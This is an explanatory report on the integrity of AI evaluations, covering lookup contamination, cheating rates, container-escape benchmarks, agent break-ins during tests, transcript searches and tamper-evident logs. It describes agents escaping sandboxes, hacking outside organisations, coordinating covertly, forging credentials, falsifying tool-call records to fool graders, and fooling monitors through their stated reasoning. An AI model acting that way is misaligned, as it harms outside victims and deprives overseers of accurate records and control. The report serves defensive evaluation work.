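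Under the restricted conditions, the software running the test removed each project's history before the agent started and restored it only for grading. It also blocked network access, except through a proxy that let agents install packages from approved sources. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

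Jain also had an AI agent read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs under the open conditions, without telling it which had passed. The agent found that the model had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and taken it from the project's history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. If the model could not have solved any of those tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The actual fall was smaller, which suggests that the model could solve about three quarters of them without looking up the answer, assuming that its results on the other tasks stayed the same. Counting lookups therefore greatly overstates how many points they added.

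The 14.1-point gap is approximate. The restrictions also blocked documentation and other legitimate help, which would make the gap too large. But agents could still install packages, and newer versions may contain the fix, which could make the gap too small. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, allowed internet access in its own SWE-bench runs so that agents could install packages, and found that agents used it to get newer versions of the code they were meant to repair. Jain adds that the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to find the existing fix more often when told to keep working without stopping.

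A gap in the sandbox can also change comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, the restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 from 6.4 points to 1.6, with both at maximum effort. Composer 2.5 went from level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 3.6 points behind it. Subtracting the same number of points from every score would not correct for this.

### When the test needs the web

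BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that a model has to answer by searching the web, so the tester can't cut off internet access. The tester has to keep the answers out of reach, usually by blocking pages known to contain them. A blocklist misses pages the tester doesn't know about, so someone also has to search the transcripts for answers that the model found in an unintended way.

A month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic ran an improved search for cheating on the model's highest-scoring setup, in which one copy of the model delegated research to others. The search flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight of them right. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%. For Claude Sonnet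 4.6, a smaller model, only five of 11 flagged answers held up, according to Anthropic, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Rerunning the questions is the better correction because it measures what the model can do without the leak. Marking the answers wrong takes less work, and Anthropic did that for three more flagged answers when it rechecked Opus 4.6's best score without helper copies. Both methods correct only the cases that the search finds. The improved search caught answers that the original had missed, but nobody knows how many it missed itself.

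### How often models try

In a study published in July 2026, AISI measured how often models attempt to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. AISI defined an attempt to cheat as any action that was out of scope or against the rules and that the model took as a shortcut to its goal, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

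All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. The figures count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would raise a score. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no published score resulted from cheating.

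A language model monitor read each run and labelled any cheating. To estimate how much the monitor missed, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. AISI doesn't report the resulting miss rate and treats its figures as lower bounds. If the monitor missed 20% of cheating runs and raised no false alarms, the true count for GPT-5.4 would be about 84 runs, or 18% of the total, rather than the 67 it labelled. Even a published miss rate would probably be too low, because the test examples left out any cheating too subtle for people to notice.

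Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for testing the sandbox beforehand. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said that the rules allowed it. Their stated reasoning was little more help. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

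### Whether models can get out

Many testers use containers as sandboxes. A container separates a program from the rest of the machine but shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, which usually makes it a stronger barrier. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well models can break out of containers.

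Each of its 18 scenarios places a container with a known weakness inside a virtual machine. A secret text lies outside the container but inside the virtual machine, so a model can prove that it escaped the container while the virtual machine still confines it. Four scenarios involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve a single container's settings or the software that runs it, and six involve the kernel. The model is told that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present.

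In the original tests, models made five attempts at each scenario. The strongest models reliably exploited common configuration mistakes, such as giving the container more privileges than it needs. They did worse on known flaws in container software and the kernel, which a tester can remove by installing updates. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model succeeded at the fourth or fifth.

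Those results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. If it also made five attempts at each scenario, it succeeded in 84% of its attempts and failed in 14. The sandbox stopped responding in all 14, so the failures may not reflect the limit of the model's ability. The newer models could use 40 times as much text per attempt, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

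The benchmark measures whether a model told to escape can use a planted weakness. It does not measure how often models would try to escape unprompted, or how well a correctly configured and updated container would hold. A model may also find flaws that nobody planted. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended ways to reach the secret text because models used them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on an ordinary container alone, and cite official British guidance that a virtual machine is the minimum.

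### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose a tester has run an evaluation 1,000 times without a breach. If each run independently has a probability p of a breach, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a tester finds no breaches in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the breach rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 1,000 runs the limit is about 0.3%, or 300 breaches in the next 100,000 runs. The rule assumes that the tester notices every breach. If the tester detects only 60% of breaches, the limit rises to about 0.5%.

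Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no breach. The tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Those incidents also show why runs may not be independent. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario in which internet access had been left on. Every run with that setting had the same open route, whether or not the model used it. A thousand clean runs would have put the breach rate below 0.3% for those models and prompts, but the network would still have been open, and a more persistent model might have used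 it far more often.

To learn how common faulty environments are, a tester has to count environments instead of runs. If the tester checks ten separately built environments and finds no open route, the 95% upper limit on the share with a fault is 26%, however many times each one runs. Trying to connect directly is also a much better check than waiting for a model to find the route. At Irregular's rate, 100 runs in a faulty environment would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

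Runs can also affect one another. In the July test in which agents misused their internet access, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. That agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. A tester who reports clean runs should therefore also say how many separately built environments the runs came from and whether they could have reached the same service.

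## Searching the records of past runs for breaches

A run counts as clean only if someone has searched its records well enough to notice a breach. In 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its past tests twice, and the first search missed a breach.

### How the first search missed a breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, and within a day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. All three happened in Irregular's misconfigured test environments. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had found breaches in six of them. In four of the six, Claude had attacked the same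 company.

The figure of 141,006 left out some runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents, staff found another set from runs with internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of another organisation's machine and read one person's private information. It happened in January, although the July announcement had dated the earliest incidents to April.

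Anthropic attributes the miss to its method. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for relevant records. The search went wrong before anyone judged the missing transcripts, so a better judge would not have helped. Two things therefore limit any search of this kind:

overall recall = share of breaches that are in the searched records × share of those that the search finds.

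The searched records contained three of the four known incidents. If they contain the same share of all breaches, a search that finds 90% of the breaches in those records has an overall recall of about 68%.

Before July, the checks were even less thorough. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can find common problems but often misses rare ones. If six runs in 141,006 contain a breach, a random 1% sample has a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 47% chance.

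### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a second search, this time of about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments, and helper agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

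Dividing the work this way is sensible, because having a model read all 481 million transcripts would be expensive. But a breach is found only if both stages catch it. If a connection was recorded only in the network log, the first pass could miss that run, leaving it among the 472 million that Claude never reviewed. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

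The second stage can fail when the reviewing model treats statements in the record as true. Anthropic tested a related tool, which monitors its internal use of Claude, on the first three incidents. In the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident. It classified the actions as permitted because Mythos 5's stated reasoning described the environment as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

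Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another of the incidents, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning. A searcher should therefore run the search twice, with and without the reasoning, and follow up the hits from both.

Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of recall. A search that misses half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% lower confidence limit on recall is only 47%. The test was also easy, because the company knew about all four incidents when it designed the search and because the runs were long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of work each. A breach that took three commands would leave far less to find. The result makes it unlikely that the searched records hold another long attack like these, but it is much weaker evidence about short or unusual breaches.

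The phrase "no case of similar severity" also allowed for milder cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed several in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including some on US government websites, and judged them significantly less severe. In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server so that it could finish a calculation. Someone else might well class that with the earlier break-ins. The phrase is hard to interpret unless the searcher defines severity in advance and lists the cases judged less severe.

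The count of four also covers only Anthropic's own tests. It leaves out AISI's July incident, which also involved Claude Mythos 5.

### Why silence from the victims was weak evidence

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the breach. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation with weak passwords may well have weak monitoring too.

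Even a victim that notices something may not know whom to tell. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, automatically removed the malicious package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Those companies could have recognized the package as malicious, but Anthropic learned where it had come from by reading its own transcripts.

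On 18 July, while working through example tasks on web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system flagged it as spam, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. Anthropic told the police in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

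Suppose each victim has a 10% chance of both noticing a breach and tracing it to the tester. If three organisations have been breached, the chance that none of them complains is 73%. If the tester had put the chance of three such breaches at 50%, hearing no complaints would lower it only to 42%.

The absence of public reports is also weak evidence because a developer may know about an incident and not disclose it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes one such case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

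### Broken restrictions and restrictions nobody set

In the AISI incident, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. No barrier failed, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had not told them to avoid using that access against real people. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 with an automated scan and expert reading.

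Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

AISI discovered the activity within three days of its start on 25 July, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. AISI was partly lucky, because it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring detected the activity afterwards only because some of the traffic looked unusual. That monitoring would miss a breach in any run whose traffic looked ordinary, so AISI had to review the other 121 runs as well. It is now auditing its earlier tests too.

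The incidents of that summer call for different searches, depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Example | Where to look | Could the tester truthfully say "no model escaped"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model broke a working restriction | OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Records from outside the sandbox, including signs of tampering on the host | No |
| The tester intended a restriction but it was not in place | The four incidents at Anthropic | Configuration records and ordinary connections in the network log | Yes |
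| The tester set no restriction | The July incident at AISI | The model's actions, compared with the purpose of the task | Yes |

The last column shows why "no escapes" is too narrow a claim. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that the models did not "escape", because a misunderstanding had left the environment online. The correction is accurate, but the models still compromised the victims' systems. In August, Anthropic reported that a scan of its recent internal tests had found no model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox. The scan did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. A checker should ask about both escapes and the use of misconfigurations.

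Instructions raise the same problem, because a model can do harm without breaking them. The rules for Haiku 4.5's web tasks barred steps such as logging in but did not forbid submitting forms, so the false police tip broke no explicit rule. In a different test, the same model submitted a form after being told to stop before the final step. Reviewers who search only for broken rules will find that case but may miss the police tip, which was worse.

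### How to search past runs

These failures suggest a procedure:

1. List every run before searching any of them. The list should come from a source other than the transcripts, such as billing records for the model, and should match the test partner's own count. Note every run whose records are missing.
2. Define a breach in writing. Include outside contact through a route left open by mistake, and decide how to count milder cases.
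3. Search the network logs as well as the transcripts, and compare the two. Someone has to explain any connection that matches no action in the transcript, especially if the model could have altered the record.
4. Plant known cases among the records, without telling the searchers which they are, and count how many they find.
5. Read a random sample of the runs that the search did not flag, drawn from every test environment.
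6. Publish the results of all these steps, including the number of runs with missing records.

The first step would probably have caught the omission in Anthropic's July review, since the missing transcripts were discovered as soon as someone had to assemble the records for an outsider.

The random sample in the fifth step can reveal a wholesale failure, such as a search program that cannot read one partner's files, but it cannot rule out a handful of breaches. If a reviewer reads 1,000 unflagged runs and finds nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all unflagged runs could still contain breaches, or about 420 runs in a review the size of Anthropic's first. Sampling from every environment matters because breaches cluster. All four incidents came from environments built by the same partner.

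A reader can do little with a negative result without knowing how many runs were searched and the search's recall, meaning the share of actual breaches it detects. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. The statement alone includes neither figure, so a reader cannot tell how much it should lower their suspicion.

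### Measuring recall with planted cases

Suppose a tester plants 50 known cases and the search finds 45. The estimated recall is then 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%.

If the search finds no breach after people have checked its hits to remove false alarms, the likelihood ratio for any one breach is the share of breaches the search misses. At 90% recall, that ratio is 0.10, and a 50% probability that the breach occurred falls to 9%. At 79% recall, it falls only to 17%. If the list of runs also left out a quarter of the breaches, a search with 90% recall would lower the probability only to about 25%. Testing the search with planted cases doesn't detect these missing runs, because the tester puts the cases into records that the search covers.

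Planted cases are also likely to be easier to find than real ones. Testers usually base them on past incidents, which somebody managed to find. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's detection tools blocked every case disclosed in October. Blocking known cases is a useful minimum standard, but it is little evidence that the tools would catch different ones. The person who writes a planted case may also know what the search looks for and include it without meaning to.

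A real transcript may also contain only a few harmful steps among nearly two thousand, and the model may have written a plausible reason for each harmful step. A short invented transcript with one obvious attack doesn't test either difficulty.

A tester can make the planted cases more realistic by hiding them in long, genuine transcripts and having people who don't know the search method write them. Some cases should include stated reasoning that excuses the action. The tester should then report recall separately for each type of case. Suppose 10 of the 50 planted cases contain such reasoning, and the search finds five of those and all 40 of the others. Overall recall is still 90%, but recall is 50% for the cases with such reasoning, the type that most resembles the Mythos 5 incident, with an interval from about 24% to 76%. Narrowing that interval would take many more planted cases of that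 type.

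## Keeping logs that others can trust

A search of past runs is reliable only if the records are complete and nobody has altered them. In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI gave outside investigators reason to doubt both.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which a model must use a specified weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and intended each agent to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and ran code on dozens of its servers.

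An alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July, and the company told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says in its technical report that staff had already traced an alert on 27 June to a similar message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had found a shortcut to the flag, but they believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI's grader did not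 read the transcripts, but the belief gave the agents a reason to interfere with records that investigators would later need.

### What the investigators had

The investigators first received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, so an agent that contributed in some unexpected way could be missing. For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts that dated from 7 to 13 July and contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The second method is better because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI already believed about the attack, but it would still leave out an agent that took part without using the board.

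The first selection of transcripts had missed most of the activity. METR took 15 messages about the attack from the board and could trace only three to an agent in that selection. OpenAI searched again and traced six, and its own larger sample suggested that the first selection held about 30% of the activity.

The transcripts gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in the output of a command. It tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them. That is accurate enough to tell when an agent joined the attack, but it may not show which of two agents acted first when hundreds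 were active at once.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. METR pieced together more than 70,000 messages and files from the archive's roughly 1.2 million entries. However, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had forged administrator credentials for the service on 13 July, which probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try to do so earlier without success, and it thinks significant changes to the archive are unlikely. It could not rule them out because it did not have the later transcripts that might show a successful attempt.

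### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

To estimate how much the final set of transcripts covered, METR drew 100 messages at random from the archive, excluding files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that produced each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart of the agent's environment had erased part of it. It could not trace the remaining message.

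METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The second figure is based on a sample of 100, and its 95% interval is about 86% to 97%.

The figure covers one message board in one week. It leaves out agents' other communication channels and anything they did without posting. The missing tenth is also not random, because a restart erases a continuous stretch of one agent's work, which could include a whole step of the attack.

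METR also drew its sample from the archive, so it could not have drawn a message that an agent had deleted. Even if agents had deleted 5,000 messages, the result would probably have looked the same. To catch deletions, a checker has to take messages that the transcripts show agents posting and look for them in the archive. METR had material for such a check in a second list of about 110,000 messages, which it compiled from the transcripts and used to sort messages by topic. It attributes the surplus over the archive's 70,000 to duplicates and failed posts. That is plausible, but a surplus of this size could also include some deleted messages.

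### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool-call records that did not match what had actually run.

All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. This is only partly reassuring, because searches tend to find the obvious cases. METR argues that if agents had managed large, well-hidden changes, some medium-sized ones would probably have turned up as well, and none did. The argument is sensible, but it assumes the search would have caught medium-sized changes. An earlier search for deception had found none of the false records, and the later one missed several cases that METR found by other means.

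OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. They could both be right if the graders and monitors read a different record, but OpenAI doesn't say which record it means. Until it does, METR's account deserves more weight because it includes a count and examples. Both reports say that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and showed little interest in deceiving people. Neither describes an agent successfully erasing anything from its transcript afterwards.

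If a developer says "the logs were not affected", a checker should ask which logs it means and whether the investigators received the same ones.

### Relying on AI analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the model usage, worth about $400,000, for free.

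These analysts made mistakes that the investigators noticed late. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in six days.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no case of the model lying about the transcripts but is not confident it would have noticed one. METR did notice that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking title. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have been too severe, partly because other agents had approved the change.

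A model from another company would not have had this conflict of interest, but it might not have been much better at noticing false records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one item in each of 115 agent records and showed the altered and original copies separately to models from three companies. The best model recognised 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people recognised 37% of the altered copies and flagged 10% of the originals. If a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has altered a record in this way, a clean verdict from the best model lowers that chance only to 35%. The alterations were made carefully, and a strong model could not pick them out even with the original beside them, so cruder changes would be easier to spot.

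METR believes, probably correctly, that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, and that nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI. Investigators can depend less on a reader's judgement if the operator (the organisation running the agents) keeps records that a simple program can check.

### Signing and chaining the entries

The scaffold, the software that runs the agent, usually writes the transcript. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the scaffold. A second model agreed. For others to trust a log, a separate process has to record it on a machine the agent cannot reach. That process should record every request from the model, every command that runs and every output, each with the time and run number.

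That process then signs each entry. A digital signature is a code calculated from the entry with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. On 13 July, 19 of the agents published public keys on the message board, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. An agent with administrator rights could still have replaced both the messages and the keys, since they were on the same board. A tester should therefore publish its public key separately from its log. It should also guard its secret key, since the forged credentials of 13 July were possible because agents had obtained a signing key.

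Signatures alone would not reveal a missing entry, because the remaining ones would still be valid. Chaining the entries helps with this. In the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents are allowed to do, each entry has a number and a hash calculated from the entry before it:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, i, content of entry i),

where H is the function that calculates the hash, or fingerprint.

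A toy version with three entries shows the effect. Suppose a log counts an agent's outside connections in three successive minutes. The toy fingerprint is the last two digits of

7 × previous fingerprint + number of connections,

starting from 50. Somebody later changes the second entry from nine connections to none.

| Entry | Original connections | Original fingerprint | Connections after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
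|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54 | 4 | 54 |
| 2 | 9 | 87 | 0 | 78 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 48 |

The second entry's fingerprint is originally 87, from 7 × 54 + 9 = 387. After the change, it is 78, from 7 × 54 + 0 = 378. The third fingerprint depends on the second, so it changes from 11 to 48 even though nobody edited the third entry.

If the old fingerprints are still in the log, a checker who recalculates them finds the mismatch at the second entry. But a careful forger would recalculate them all and leave a consistent log that ends in 48. Only someone who had kept the original final value, 11, could then detect the change. The forger could also delete the third entry, leaving a valid chain of two that ends in 87. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed DNA, recommends storing the latest hash and the number of entries separately from the log, because the beginning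 of a valid chain is always valid.

The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing the third entry to 65 connections would bring the final fingerprint back to 11. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody has published a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.

### Lodging fingerprints with an outside party

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log, to which entries can be added but not changed, still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash and entry count to an outside party at regular intervals.

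Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no entry follows it. It also could not detect a rival version of the log, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the logs with fingerprints stored externally exposed every case.

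They recorded the fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They think this is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust; otherwise, a timestamping service or a public register of hashes may be enough. Most evaluations with an outside checker could use a simpler method, such as emailing the checker the latest hash every few minutes.

The operator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last fingerprint went out. With one event per second and one fingerprint per 100 events, that is up to 100 seconds of records. Even a daily fingerprint of the files on the shared service could have shown METR whether anyone had changed the messages of 8 to 12 July before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

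### A second record and a retention period

The transcript also needs a second record to compare it with. A network log is the obvious choice because the firewall writes it, not the scaffold. Dai and colleagues went further, recording from outside the scaffold all its exchanges with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A program then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records, which suggested that the scaffold had left something out or made something up. On runs of GPT-5.5, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

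It also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its own record in 19 of 28 runs, with no sign in those records that anything was missing.

The runs lasted no more than seven minutes. The method also assumes that the scaffold cannot write to the outside record, but agents that gain administrator rights, as they did in July, might be able to write to it. The network log therefore belongs on separate machines, with its own fingerprints sent to the outside party.

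If an outside organisation runs the test, the developer's servers and the tester's sandbox can each record every call to the model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the outside record exactly. When a developer tests its own model, both records belong to the same company, so it matters more that fingerprints of the records are lodged outside the company.

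The operator has to decide before the run how long to keep the logs. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its breach of January 2026, and any log kept for only 90 days would have been gone by then. Restarting the agent's environment should never delete log entries, though it did in many of the July transcripts. If an incident comes to light, the operator should suspend all deletion until the investigation is over.

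### What such a log cannot show

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Signatures and hash chains protect only integrity, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If an action never passes through the recorder, the chain is still valid without it. A second record can capture some of the events missing from the first, but others may be missing from both.

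A log can also be false from the start. Dai and colleagues gave a scaffold a hash chain and made it write a false record in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added an invented sentence. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the entries after the scaffold wrote them. Comparing the logs with the outside record exposed all 28 false records.

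Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that before anyone reads the logs, the parties write down the exact claim, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for deciding. Take the claim that no run in the first week of March contacted an address outside an approved list. One genuine logged connection to another address contradicts it, even if half of the other logs are lost. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that all traffic had to pass through the firewall and that the firewall's log for the week is complete. Without that evidence, the claim is undecidable. By this standard, it is undecidable whether agents altered the July message archive before OpenAI copied it.

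From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. But as Zhao notes, it does not specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

Even perfect logs can't establish intent. In Zhao's example, a user confirms an email before an agent sends it. The log records a confirmation from the user's account but not what the user understood. METR's conclusion that the July agents wanted to fool a grader rests largely on the agents' stated reasoning. A signed log could prove that a model wrote those words, but not that they reflect why it acted.

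### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Signing and chaining add little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Lodging a fingerprint for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events, at the fees they assumed. If the 1,300 transcripts from July had contained 10,000 actions each, logging them at those rates would have taken about 7 gigabytes, ten minutes of computing and $300. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events, and long outputs would need more space. An outside record like that of Dai and colleagues needs at least as much storage as the records it checks.

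Better logs would have removed some of the doubts about whether the evidence was sound, but they would not have saved METR most of its $400,000, because someone would still have had to work out what the agents were doing. OpenAI's published plan after the incident adds network monitoring, sensors on its machines and automated reading of stated reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action being discovered. It doesn't mention signed or chained logs, or fingerprints held outside the company. The monitoring should help OpenAI's own staff stop the next incident sooner, but it gives outsiders no new way to check the company's account afterwards.

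Privacy is a harder problem, because a log that can't be altered may contain data that should be deleted, such as the stolen credentials that agents posted on the July message board. One solution is to chain only hashes of the contents and store the contents separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system described in *aiAuthZ* wipes the encrypted contents and keeps the chain, which still shows that each event took place and how it ended. Short or predictable contents need a random number added before hashing, as sealed tasks do.

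The same design lets a company protect its secrets. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, every entry has its own decryption key, so a company can open three entries out of a thousand and an auditor can confirm that those three match the fingerprints lodged at the time. The company could open only the entries that suit it, so the auditor should choose which ones to see. The company could still refuse to open some of them, but it could not hide that they exist.

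## Planting a cue to see whether the stated reasoning admits it

Testers need an experiment to find out whether a model's stated reasoning explains what it did. In the most common one, they add a hint to the prompt and check whether the stated reasoning of a model that used the hint includes that fact.

### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process behind the answer, is easy to confuse with plausibility, correctness and completeness.

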